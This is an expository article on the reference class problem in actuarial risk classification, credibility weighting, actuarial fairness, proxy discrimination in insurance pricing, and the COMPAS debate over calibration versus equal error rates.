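# Actuarial Risk Classification, Algorithmic Fairness and the Choice of Reference Class

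## Why the data do not fix one person's risk

Actuarial risk classification is the practice of sorting people into groups and pricing their insurance by each group's past claims. Life insurers sort by age and health, and motor insurers by age, address and driving record. Computer programs that score defendants, borrowers or patients also estimate what will happen to one person from records of what happened to others. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when such scores are just to the people scored. In all of these uses, somebody has to decide which other people are similar enough to learn from, and the records alone do not determine the answer.

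An insurer can observe how often drivers of some kind have claimed and what the claims cost, but not one driver's risk for the coming year. The average claim cost per person in a group is the group's expected loss. A premium is the price of cover, and a glossary from the American Academy of Actuaries links it to expected loss by defining a rate as an estimate of the expected value of future costs. Real premiums also cover expenses and profit, which the examples below leave out. A risk class is a group of insured people who pay the same rate because they share certain recorded traits, called rating factors. Philosophers use the more general term reference class for any group whose observed frequency of an outcome is used to estimate the probability of that outcome for one of its members. The reference class problem is that one person belongs to many such groups with different frequencies,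 and the data alone do not show which to use.

### Four groups of drivers

Suppose an insurer covers 400 drivers, 100 in each of four groups. In one year, 20 young city drivers, 10 young country drivers, 10 old city drivers and 4 old country drivers each make one claim, which costs the insurer 1,000. The insurer can sort the drivers by age, by place, by both or not at all, and it charges each class its expected loss.

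| Group (100 drivers each) | Claim rate | Price by age | Price by place | Price by both | One pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, city | 0.20 | 150 | 150 | 200 | 110 |
| Young, country | 0.10 | 150 | 70 | 100 | 110 |
| Old, city | 0.10 | 70 | 150 | 100 | 110 |
| Old, country | 0.04 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Total collected | | 44,000 | 44,000 | 44,000 | 44,000 |

A young country driver pays 150, 70, 100 or 110 for the same cover, depending on how the insurer classifies drivers. Both the 150 and the 70 are calculated correctly, since the 200 young drivers made 30 claims and the 200 country drivers made 14. Every scheme takes in 44,000 and pays out 44,000, because a class that pays its own average cost covers its own claims wherever the boundaries are drawn. As long as all 400 drivers keep buying, the insurer has no solvency reason to prefer one scheme to another. Whether any of the four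 prices is fair is a separate question.

Finer sorting makes prices more accurate on average, but this does not show that 100 is the young country driver's real expected loss and the other figures are rougher versions of it. Measured against the four group averages, the mean squared error of the prices falls from 3,300 with a single pool to 1,700 with sorting by age alone, and to zero with sorting by both traits. Yet sorting by age makes the young country driver's price less accurate, because it is off by 50 and the single-pool price is off by only 10. The 100 is also only an average. If the insurer later learned that half of the young country drivers mostly drive at night and claim at a rate of 0.16, while the other half claim at 0.04, the 100 would split into 160 and 40, just as the 150 for young drivers split into 200 and 100.

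### Venn's insurance office

The English logician John Venn gave the problem its classic treatment in *The Logic of Chance* (1866, last revised 1888). He imagined a man called John Smith, with nothing to show which class to put him in. Smith has an indefinite number of attributes, and each makes him a member of another class. In ordinary logic this causes no difficulty. If no man with a certain cancer lives five years, and Smith has it, he will not live five years, and no other true generalisation can contradict that conclusion. But proportions for different classes can be consistent with one another and still support very different expectations about the same man. In Venn's invented figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty survive another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer, and Smith may belong to all three classes.

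Venn thought the difficulty was mild when each class falls within a wider one, as Englishmen fall within men and men within animals. A narrower class resembles Smith in more respects, so its statistics suit him better. It also contains fewer people, and an average over a handful of cases is unstable. The statistician therefore widens the class by dropping one attribute after another, and stops when widening it further would lose more in similarity than it gained in numbers. Venn saw insurance offices doing this. They charged consumptives (people with tuberculosis) a much higher premium because their mortality differed so much from other people's. For accident insurance, they sorted trades roughly into ordinary, hazardous and extra-hazardous instead of pricing each trade separately. As an office's business grew, it could split off more trades. On this account, Smith's estimated risk can change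 because his insurer has sold more policies, even if nothing about Smith has changed.

Classes that overlap are harder when neither contains the other. Suppose that a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives. Venn replied that these figures leave wholly open whether a consumptive Englishman should go, since the consumptive English might nearly all die there or nearly all recover, and both figures would still be true. A doctor would guess that the state of a man's lungs matters more than his birthplace, but that guess draws on medical knowledge beyond the two figures. Similarly, in the driver example, an insurer who had only the age table and the place table could not work out the rate for young country drivers, because any number of claims from zero to fourteen among those 100 people fits both tables exactly.

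Venn argued that an insurance office could insure the consumptive Englishman at either average. If it used the English rate, it would not need to know how many Englishmen were consumptive, because the average already reflected that proportion. The same was true of the consumptive rate. Venn thought a separate calculation for consumptive Englishmen was the only rational plan, but the office would not go wrong in the long run without one, provided its customers did not act on the tables. Once consumptive Englishmen saw them, they would all present themselves as consumptives and pay the lower rate. The English class would lose its healthiest lives in Madeira and the consumptive class would gain its unhealthiest, so mortality in both would rise above the published figures. Venn compared such tables to a prophecy that defeats itself once people hear it.

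If the insurer publishes both the age prices and the place prices and lets each driver choose, the young country drivers pick the country price and the old city drivers pick the price for the old, both of which are 70. Only the young city drivers still pay 150. The insurer now collects 36,000 against claims of 44,000. To break even, it has to raise the price for young city drivers from 150 to 200 and the price for everybody else from 70 to 80, as Venn's argument implies.

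Actuaries call this adverse selection, the change in who buys insurance when people act on knowing that a price is good or bad for them. It can also happen in the single pool, where old country drivers pay 110 for an expected loss of 40. If they give up their cover, the other 300 drivers cost an average of 133 each, which is more than the expected loss of 100 for young country and old city drivers. If those drivers leave too, only the young city drivers remain, and they pay 200. Real pools need not collapse this way, since people will pay somewhat more than their expected loss for protection and the law often requires drivers to insure. But some have failed. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005), which guides American actuaries on risk classification, cites the nineteenth-century assessment societies, which sold life insurance at rates that disregarded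 age. The proposed revision of that standard, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, describes how adverse selection can start. When an insurer does not use a trait, or is not allowed to, people who have it may apply in greater numbers or for larger amounts.

So solvency restricts the choice of classes once customers can respond. But the restriction depends on what customers know and what rival insurers offer, and it need not lead to the class that predicts best. If neither the young country drivers nor any competitor has noticed that night driving matters, an insurer can keep charging all those drivers 100 indefinitely.

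Venn preferred the class whose members resemble the individual in as many respects as possible, provided it is large enough. He thought a narrower class was no more right in the long run, but that it gave fewer and smaller errors along the way. He therefore did not consider the choice of class arbitrary, but he did not accept that the resulting figure belonged to John Smith. Averages for two different groups cannot contradict each other. They seem to conflict when we treat one of them as a fact about Smith himself.

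### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher who named the reference class problem, turned Venn's advice into a rule that one should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, that means the death rate among tubercular men of forty, and a careful physician will take an X-ray to narrow the class further. A trait can be ignored only if it makes no difference to the frequency, as with the first letter of the patient's name. Like Venn, Reichenbach held that the probability belongs to the class. He regarded acting on it in a single case as placing a bet, and he defended narrow classes on the grounds that using them makes more bets succeed. If an event happens half the time in some class, always betting on it succeeds half the time. If the class is split into two equal parts, where the event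 happens a quarter and three-quarters of the time, betting against it in the first part and on it in the second succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

Counting won bets is less useful to a motor insurer, because "no claim" is the better bet in all four groups of drivers and wins 356 times out of 400 under every scheme. A narrower class makes the price more accurate, so the case for narrowing has to rest on the size of the errors or on adverse selection.

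The rule of preferring the narrowest class also fails in some cases. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, the philosopher Paul Thorn illustrates this with the question of whether his neighbour's dachshund, Flint, will live to twelve. If 60 per cent of small-breed dogs do and 40 per cent of boarhounds do, and Flint is both, neither class is the narrower. The class that contains only Flint is the narrowest possible, but its frequency is either zero or one, which is no help in predicting whether he will reach twelve. Contrived classes are also a problem. Flint together with all the dachshunds that died before twelve is a narrower class than dachshunds in general, but its survival rate, which is near zero, is a poor guide to Flint's chances. The usual remedy for contrived classes is to admit only natural or relevant groupings, though Thorn complains that earlier theories left that restriction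 unexplained. For the class of one, the philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed that a narrow class should override a broad one only when its statistics are informative enough to conflict with the broad one's. If a quarter of Californians hold degrees, and the share among southern Californians is known only to lie between 10 and 40 per cent, the figure for all Californians still applies to someone from the south.

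Where two classes overlap, Reichenbach drew no conclusion and asked for more data. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, thinks this too cautious. He pairs each member of one class with each member of the other, keeps the pairs in which both have the outcome or neither does, and reads off the frequency among the pairs that remain. For class frequencies r and s this comes to

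rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)),

which gives 0.5 for Flint. That seems reasonable. It works badly for the drivers. With 0.15 for the young and 0.07 for country dwellers, the formula yields about 0.013, far below both tables and below the true group rate of 0.10. The reason is that it treats one half as the neutral point, so two rates under a half drag each other down, even when one of them is high for a driver. Multiplying the odds for the two classes and dividing by the odds for all drivers gives 0.097, which is very close. But that calculation assumes that age and place are independent among drivers who claim and also among drivers who do not, and the two tables cannot confirm it.

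The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem arises even if probabilities are not frequencies. Versions of every major interpretation face it, whether they take probability to be a ratio of equally possible cases, a degree of evidential support, a physical tendency or a degree of belief. Somebody still has to choose the set of cases, the evidence, the physical set-or-up or the facts that should determine the belief. Other versions avoid the problem, for instance by allowing any coherent set of beliefs, but Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's actions. He then separates two questions. The first, what Smith's probability really is, goes away if all probability is conditional, since the chance of a claim can be 0.15 given youth and 0.07 given a country address without contradiction. The second,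 which condition to act on, remains, and an insurer faces it when setting a price. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the same point in medicine. He replies to a proposal to read a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief that the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should bear on the belief. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical methods that use many classes together can reduce the problem across a large number of predictions but cannot solve it for one individual.

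### Credibility weighting

Actuaries have a working compromise between the narrow class and the broad one, which is to use both. They call it credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × class rate + (1 − Z) × wider rate, with Z = n/(n + K).

The number of observations in the narrow class, such as drivers each observed for a year, is n, and Z, the credibility, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a class of 100 drivers has an observed claim rate of 0.12, the wider class has a rate of 0.06, and K = 300. Then Z is 100/400, or 0.25, and the estimate is 0.03 + 0.045 = 0.075. With 900 drivers, Z would be 0.75 and the estimate 0.105. The estimate moves gradually towards the narrow class's rate as records for that class accumulate, so an actuary does not have to rely on one class alone, as Venn's statistician did.

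K is the number of observations at which the class's own record and the wider rate get equal weight. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, from Open Actuarial Textbooks, sets out the model named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann. In that model, K is the average variance of outcomes within a class, which is the year-to-year luck that remains when the true rate is fixed, divided by the variance of true rates between classes. K is higher when luck makes a class's record less reliable, and lower when classes differ so much that the wider rate is less relevant to each. If the claim rates of the four driver groups are their true rates, the two variances are 0.0946 and 0.0033, so K is about 29 and each group of 100 gets a credibility of 0.78. A K of 300 suits classes that are much more alike. With a mean rate of 0.06, it implies that the true rates have a standard deviation of only about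 0.014.

The same formula works for a single person, with that person's own past years as the narrow class. In an example from a Society of Actuaries study note, the two available estimates of a driver's accident frequency are 0.20 and 0.60, and the better estimate is somewhere in between.

Actuaries use judgement at several points. They estimate K from data or, as Open Actuarial Textbooks notes, sometimes simply select it, choosing a small K for estimates that respond quickly to experience or a large K for stable estimates. The Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to balance having similar expected outcomes within each class against having classes large enough for credible inference, and leaves that balance to professional judgement. It also allows different classes for different purposes, so an insurer may classify the same people one way to set prices and another way to set reserves.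 A proposed revision of its standard, open for comment until May 2024, describes the balance in similar terms. The Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that a task force was still working on the revision in 2025.

The formula also needs the rate for a wider class, but it does not specify which class to use. Open Actuarial Textbooks mentions the average over all classes and, when an insurer is updating an existing plan, the current rate for the class. Other choices are just as easy to compute. Suppose the insurer has 100 young country drivers with an observed rate of 0.10 and gives that record a credibility of 0.25. The price is 137.50 if the wider class is young drivers, 77.50 if it is country drivers, and 107.50 if it is everybody. A careful actuary would estimate K separately for each wider class, which would change these prices but not make them equal. More data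 brings them closer together, and at a credibility of 0.9 they are 105, 97 and 101. The choice of wider class therefore matters most when the narrow class is small, which is the situation the formula is meant for.

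## Actuarial fairness and the traits that may define a risk class

Insurers usually defend their risk classes by appealing to actuarial fairness. An actuarially fair premium equals the expected loss of people with the same rating factors, before expenses and profit. If Y is a person's loss over the year and X is the list of factors the insurer uses, then

premium(x) = E[Y | X = x],

which is the average loss among people whose factors take the values x. It resembles a calibrated risk score, one whose stated rate matches the observed rate among the people who receive it.

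The definition doesn't specify which factors X contains, so all four of the young country driver's possible prices are actuarially fair. Community rating, under which everyone pays the same premium whatever their risk, is formally actuarially fair for an insurer that uses no factors, though most writers treat it as the opposite of actuarial fairness. At the other extreme, if X contained enough factors to predict with certainty who will crash, each premium would equal the loss itself and no risk would remain to insure.

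In *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) call E[Y | X, D] actuarially fair, where D stands for sensitive traits such as sex. They call E[Y | X], which pools people across those traits, solidarity fair. But an insurer that had never recorded D would calculate the same E[Y | X] and call it actuarially fair.

Since the formula cannot justify a choice of factors, the justification has to come from an argument about people. The argument is that each person has their own risk, that the premium measures it, and that people should pay only for their own risk. Frees and Huang (2021), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, associate this view with investor-owned companies, where insurance looks like separate contracts between the firm and each customer. The view fits social insurance less well, because governments often subsidise one group at another's expense.

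### Whose risk the premium measures

Venn had already denied that a class average belongs to any one member of the class. The average is a sound guide for an insurer because the insurer covers many people, a reason that does not apply to the individual customer. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 young country drivers, each with an independent 0.10 chance of losing 1,000 in a year. It expects to pay out 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of 30,000, so its cost per driver will be 100, give or take about 3. Each driver, however, will lose either nothing or 1,000. Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, add that most people buy only a few policies in their lives, so they have no long run of contracts over which expected loss would be the obvious yardstick.

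A defender of actuarial fairness can stop claiming that the premium measures a private fact about the driver and say instead that the premium is the best estimate from the available information. That position is easier to hold, but it makes the fair price depend on what information is available, so the price changes whenever the insurer buys a new set of records or a regulator forbids the use of an old one.

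Heras and colleagues drop expected loss as the benchmark for a fair price. On their account, a price is fair if both parties are equally uncertain about the insured event, share what they know and find the bargain worthwhile. They take the idea from the seventeenth-century French jurist Jean Domat, who imagined childless friends paying into a fund for the dowries of any daughters they might have. Some would have only sons and get nothing back, but when they signed, none of them knew who that would be.

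*What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, by Heras, Pradier and Teira, describes how early annuity pricing used both ideas. In 1671 the Dutch statesman Jan de Witt derived chances of death from the terms of a fair contract. In his example, two people aged 40 and 58 agree that the younger will receive 2,000 florins if the older dies within six months, and the older will receive 3,000 if the younger does. If neither thinks the contract a bad one, the older person's chance of dying must be one and a half times the younger's. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley worked in the other direction, taking the odds from death records in Breslau and deriving the price from them. His method seemed to offer an objective price, but over the next century other people compiled tables from other populations, and the tables gave conflicting prices for the same annuity.

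The standard of equal uncertainty is hard to meet when an insurer with a tracking device in the car can predict a driver's claims better than she can. Heras and colleagues answer that regulators correct this imbalance by deciding which factors insurers may use. Night driving predicts claims well, but in a survey they cite, only 30 per cent of Americans accepted it as a factor, because it would penalise people who work night shifts. They concede that no systematic justification exists for such regulatory decisions. Equal uncertainty also does not help a person whose poor prospects are known to both sides. A woman with a diagnosed heart condition may know exactly as much about her future as her insurer does and still be unable to afford the price they would agree on.

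### Whether people should pay for their own risk

Charging a higher premium to someone with an inherited disease troubles people who think of insurance as solidarity. Chalkias (2025), in *That's Not Fair*, describes solidarity as the many paying for the losses of the few who suffer misfortune through no fault of their own. Someone with an inherited disease did nothing to cause it, but the higher premium makes them pay more because of it. Frees and Huang observe that opinions vary with the product. Many countries treat health insurance as a social good that everyone should have, while people more often regard life insurance as a private purchase.

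An egalitarian reply is to compare what people gain from insurance instead of what they pay. Charles has a genetic disease and expects health costs of 5,000 a year, while David expects 3,500. Each would pay up to 25 per cent more than his expected costs to avoid the uncertainty, so Charles would pay at most 6,250 and David 4,375. At a flat price of 4,250, Charles gains 2,000 and David gains 125. At risk-based prices of 5,000 and 3,500, they gain 1,250 and 875. The total gain is 2,125 either way, but risk-based prices divide it more equally.

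This result depends on willingness to pay rising with expected loss. With two people, risk-based prices give more equal gains only if the amount the high-risk person is willing to pay exceeds the amount the low-risk person is willing to pay by more than half the difference in their expected losses. Here, Charles must be willing to pay over 750 more than David. If his illness has kept him poor and he can pay no more than 5,000, the flat price gives Charles a gain of 750 and David a gain of 125, while risk-based prices give them 0 and 875. The gains are then more equal under the flat price.

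Even where the assumption holds, the reply covers only the gains from buying a policy, and Charles still pays 1,500 a year more than David because he is ill. The reply's defenders would compensate Charles through taxes, because a subsidy inside the premium gives David a reason to leave the pool, which is adverse selection, and the government may then have to force him to stay. They accept that the case for community rating is strong where regulating insurers is the only politically possible way to secure basic care. The reply therefore works better for voluntary cover, such as life insurance, than for health care.

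### Four tests for a trait

Most countries let insurers classify people by some traits but not others. Frees and Huang, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, list several considerations that influence people's judgements about which traits an insurer may use. Four of them matter most in the disputes below: whether the trait predicts claims, whether people can control it, whether it causes claims, and whether people have used it to mistreat a group.

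Smoking does well on all four tests in life insurance, but most other traits do well on some and poorly on others. A credit score predicts car insurance claims, but nobody can clearly explain what causes the link, and Heras and colleagues report that American legislators have resisted its use for that reason. Nobody controls their age, yet people may tolerate pricing by age because everyone who lives long enough is young at one time and old at another.

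None of the four criteria is enough on its own to decide which traits may define a risk class. A predictive criterion would allow the use of race wherever race correlates with losses. A causal criterion is hard to meet, since it took decades of research to establish that smoking causes early death. A history of mistreatment explains why skin colour is a worse factor than eye colour, but gives little guidance on a trait that merely correlates with skin colour.

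A less obvious weakness of control is that banning unchosen traits does not necessarily help people who have been unlucky. For example, poor families may live in cheap houses beside a fire-prone forest because they can afford nothing else, while rich families have inherited mansions far away from it. A ban on unchosen factors would stop the insurer from charging the poor families more for fire risk, but it would also stop the insurer from charging them less for their cheaper houses.

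The tests gave conflicting results for sex in *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The Department required women to pay 14.84 per cent more into its pension fund than comparable men. Men and women received equal monthly pensions, but women lived longer on average, so their pensions cost more on average. Sex passed the test of prediction, which neither side disputed, but failed the tests of control and history. Its causal role was unclear, since part of the difference in longevity might have been due to men smoking more.

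The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Department. Congress had forbidden employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex, and Justice Stevens wrote that this policy required "fairness to individuals, rather than fairness to classes". Many women die sooner than the average man, and such a woman would have taken home less pay throughout her career without receiving the longer pension meant to make up for it.

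The Department argued that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. Stevens answered that such subsidies are common in group insurance. Healthy workers subsidise the sick, unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones, and he thought only habit made one subsidy seem less fair than another. The Department also charged men and women equally for its death benefit, which is worth less to people who live longer, so by its own reasoning it was overcharging women for that benefit. Stevens noted that white babies born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than nonwhite babies, so if accurate statistics alone could justify a charge, an employer could charge by race.

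Chief Justice Burger dissented on this point, arguing that an employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for a job, but nobody can find out in advance how long she will live. He concluded that relying on sound statistics treats women "as individually as it is possible to do". He regarded sex as a measurable stand-in for all the unknown causes of longevity, biological or cultural.

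Burger had a point, because the majority's standard, taken literally, would abolish risk classes. Many smokers outlive the average non-smoker, and no insurer can tell beforehand which ones will. But he also wrote that every woman has the same statistical possibility of outliving men, which is true only if the fund considers nothing except sex. Smoking and marital status would each separate women into groups with different odds, and the Department had used neither. The Court cited a study from around 1950 in which married men of twenty could expect to reach 70.9 and divorced men only 60.6. The Court decided the case on Congress's list of forbidden grounds, as Stevens acknowledged when he called fairness between classes a matter for the legislature.

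The ruling applied to employers. Stevens said that an employer could still set aside equal sums for men and women and let them buy pensions on the open market. Burger noted that insurers in that market were free to use separate tables for each sex. The European Court of Justice went further in *Test-Achats* (2011) and barred insurers themselves from using sex as a rating factor. Heras and colleagues note that the industry called that decision unfair.

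### Why deleting a trait is not enough

An insurer that stops using a trait may still charge for it through other traits. Suppose members of group A cost 200 a year on average and members of group B cost 100, wherever they live. The two groups are equal in size, as are the two districts, but A makes up 80 per cent of the north and 20 per cent of the south. The insurer deletes group membership from its records and prices by district. Northerners pay 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180 and southerners pay 120, so a member of B in the north pays 180 for an expected loss of 100. Members of A now pay 168 on average and members of B pay 132, so 36 of the original difference of 100 remains.

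District is a proxy here, a permitted trait that predicts the outcome partly because it is correlated with a forbidden one, and in this example that correlation is the only reason. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats the problem as omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a regression leaves out a relevant variable. One can test for it by adding the forbidden trait to the regression and checking whether the effect of the permitted one changes. In this example, the effect of living in the north falls from 60 to zero. New York's insurance regulator requires insurers to show that their variables do not act as proxies in ways that produce unlawful discrimination, and a test of this kind is one way to comply.

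The insurer could simply drop district, since it has no effect of its own. But many proxies also carry real information. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give the example of diabetes, which raises medical costs directly and is also more common in some ethnic groups. Their method keeps such traits and changes how the insurer averages. Let μ(x, d) be the expected loss of people with permitted traits x and protected trait d. An insurer that ignores d charges

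μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x),

summed over the values of d. The term P(d | x) is the share of people with traits x who belong to group d, and the proxy effect enters through it. The discrimination-free price replaces that share with the group's share of the whole population:

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d).

Both districts then pay 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.

If a permitted trait has its own effect on claims, the formula preserves it. In an invented health portfolio from the same paper, women claim more often than men and make up 85 per cent of smokers but only 30 per cent of non-smokers. If the insurer ignores sex, the claim rates are 0.229 for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. The discrimination-free rates are 0.200 and 0.184. Smokers still pay more, but most of the original difference came from the higher share of women among them.

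### What the discrimination-free price needs

To estimate μ(x, d), the insurer must know the protected trait for a good sample of its customers, but it does not need to ask each new applicant. A rule against collecting data on race therefore prevents insurers from removing the influence of race in this way. Auditors often guess race from other information instead, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that these guesses distort the results. The formula also fails when some combination of traits has no members. For example, if a degree from a women's college is a permitted trait, the insurer has no data on men with that degree from which to estimate their losses.

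The prices may also fail to cover the claims. In the smoking example, they bring in 110.8 against claims of 112. Lindholm and colleagues correct this by raising the weight on women from 44.8 to 48.3 per cent. In the district example, total premiums match total claims, but the insurer loses an average of 30 on each northerner and makes an average of 30 on each southerner. A rival could win over the southerners with a lower price. Zhang and colleagues therefore require each group of people with the same permitted traits to cover its own claims. With one price per district, northerners would then have to pay at least 180, which is the proxy price. Zhang and colleagues' "solidarity fair" premium is the same quantity that Lindholm and colleagues call the unawareness price and consider open to indirect discrimination.

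Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, look for prices that do not respond to small changes in the protected trait but still cover expected losses. Such prices may not exist when the law protects several traits at once. In that case, Miao and Pesenti solve the problem for each trait separately and combine the solutions.

Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, prove that charging everyone a price that matches their risk also limits how similar the price classes can be in group make-up. In the district example, prices of 200 and 100 match risk only if one class is entirely A and the other entirely B. If every class has the same mix and pays its own average cost, everyone pays 150, which is 50 above or below their group's expected loss.

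Lindholm and colleagues leave the choice of weights largely free, so the insurer faces the reference class problem again when it chooses which population to average over. Suppose A makes up half the insurer's customers but only 30 per cent of the people who might buy a policy. Weights based on customers give a price of 150. Weights based on potential buyers give 130, and the insurer loses an average of 20 per customer. Hansen and colleagues show that changing the reference population also changes the measured effect of a tariff on each protected group.

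The method also does not repair past injustice, as Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the groups symmetrically, so it would remove a proxy charge against the privileged group if that group were the costlier one.

### Current rules

The law on algorithmic underwriting was still unsettled in late 2026. Colorado has had a statute against unfair discrimination in insurance, SB 21-169, since 2021. In May 2026 it replaced its general AI Act with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers insurance decisions, as the journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Companies must tell people when they use automated tools for such decisions. After an adverse outcome, they must explain the decision within 30 days and tell the person how to request a human review. The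 detailed rules were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for that hearing, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk uses. EU law also requires insurers to charge a man and a woman with the same rating factors the same premium, but experts disagree about proxies for sex. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) treats them as permitted, while Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, read the law as forbidding indirect discrimination too.

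## COMPAS and what calibration says about a person

Many computer scientists came to these questions through a dispute over a criminal risk score. COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, is now called Equivant. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 news investigation that started the dispute, describes a set of 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The questions cover, for instance, whether a parent ever went to prison and how many friends take illegal drugs, but not race. The philosopher Robert Long's *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that the company says its pretrial prediction of reoffending uses only six features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, many American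 states and localities use COMPAS to help officials decide on bail, sentences and parole. The figures in the dispute are much older than that description and come from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014.

### ProPublica's study of Broward County

Judges in Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained two years of scores and searched court records up to April 2016 for later arrests. The reporters counted defendants as reoffenders if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They treated every score of 5 or above as high risk, although the program labels 5 to 7 as medium. Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, most of them black or white.

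| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled high risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those labelled high risk | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who were labelled high risk. Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, 805 (45%) had a high-risk label, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Nearly half of the white defendants who reoffended had a low-risk label, a larger share than among black defendants who reoffended. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people.

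Northpointe replied that its scores predicted equally well for both races. Among defendants labelled high-risk, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. At each score from 1 to 10, the two groups had roughly the same chance of rearrest.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake, which Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) by plotting the dates on which people were scored. A two-year follow-up that ends in April 2016 should include only people scored by April 2014. ProPublica applied that cutoff to people with no new arrest but not to reoffenders, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Dropping them lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The false positive rates stay the same, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates hardly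 move. But the high-risk label looks less reliable, because if the error rates hold, the share of high-risk defendants with a new arrest falls from 61 to about 52 per cent.

Both sides used arrests to measure reoffending. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that American police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor drug crimes. A score can therefore match the arrest rates of both groups and still overstate the risk that black defendants will commit a crime. Practitioners often predict arrests for violent offences instead, because they believe these records are less distorted.

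### Why both sets of figures could be correct

A score is calibrated if, among people given a score of r, a share r have the outcome. Calibration within groups requires this to hold separately in each of a chosen set of groups. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so Northpointe's defenders needed only the weaker claim that a given score goes with the same rate of rearrest in both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found this approximately true, and she showed why the error rates had to differ anyway. For any group and any cutoff,

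FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who have the outcome. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome who are labelled low risk.

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, 500 people reoffend and 300 of them are labelled high-risk. Those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone with the label, so another 200 people have the label but do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 200 out of 500, or 40 per cent. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.3 and the same PPV and FNR, 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders have the label, so the false positive rate is about 17 per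 cent. The label is equally reliable in both groups and identifies the same share of reoffenders, but the false positive rate is more than twice as high in the group with the higher base rate. Lowering that group's rate to 17 per cent with the same PPV would raise its FNR from 40 per cent to about 74 per cent.

A calibrated score can have different PPVs in different groups. Suppose the cutoff is 5 and, among people who score 5 or higher, one group has a larger share of 10s and the other a larger share of 5s. The PPV will be higher in the group with more 10s.

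Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that needs no cutoff. Besides calibration within groups, they asked that people who have the outcome should average the same score in both groups, and that people who do not have it should as well. All these conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. The reason is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If people with the outcome average y in both groups, and people without it average x, then

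p = py + (1 − p)x.

Unless prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0), only one value of p solves this equation, so both groups must have the same base rate p. Requiring only approximate equality does not help much, because the base rates must still be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect.

Neither theorem establishes which condition fairness requires, but Chouldechova gives a reason to care about false positives. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a penalty, then the average penalties of black and white people who will not reoffend differ by that amount times the difference in their false positive rates. At ProPublica's rates, a label that added ten months would give black non-reoffenders about two months more on average than white ones.

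But the false positive rate also depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the police arrest 500 more people from the group with the base rate of 0.5, and all of them are labelled low-risk and none reoffends. The group's false positive rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent, although nothing has changed for the 200 people whom the program wrongly labelled high-risk.

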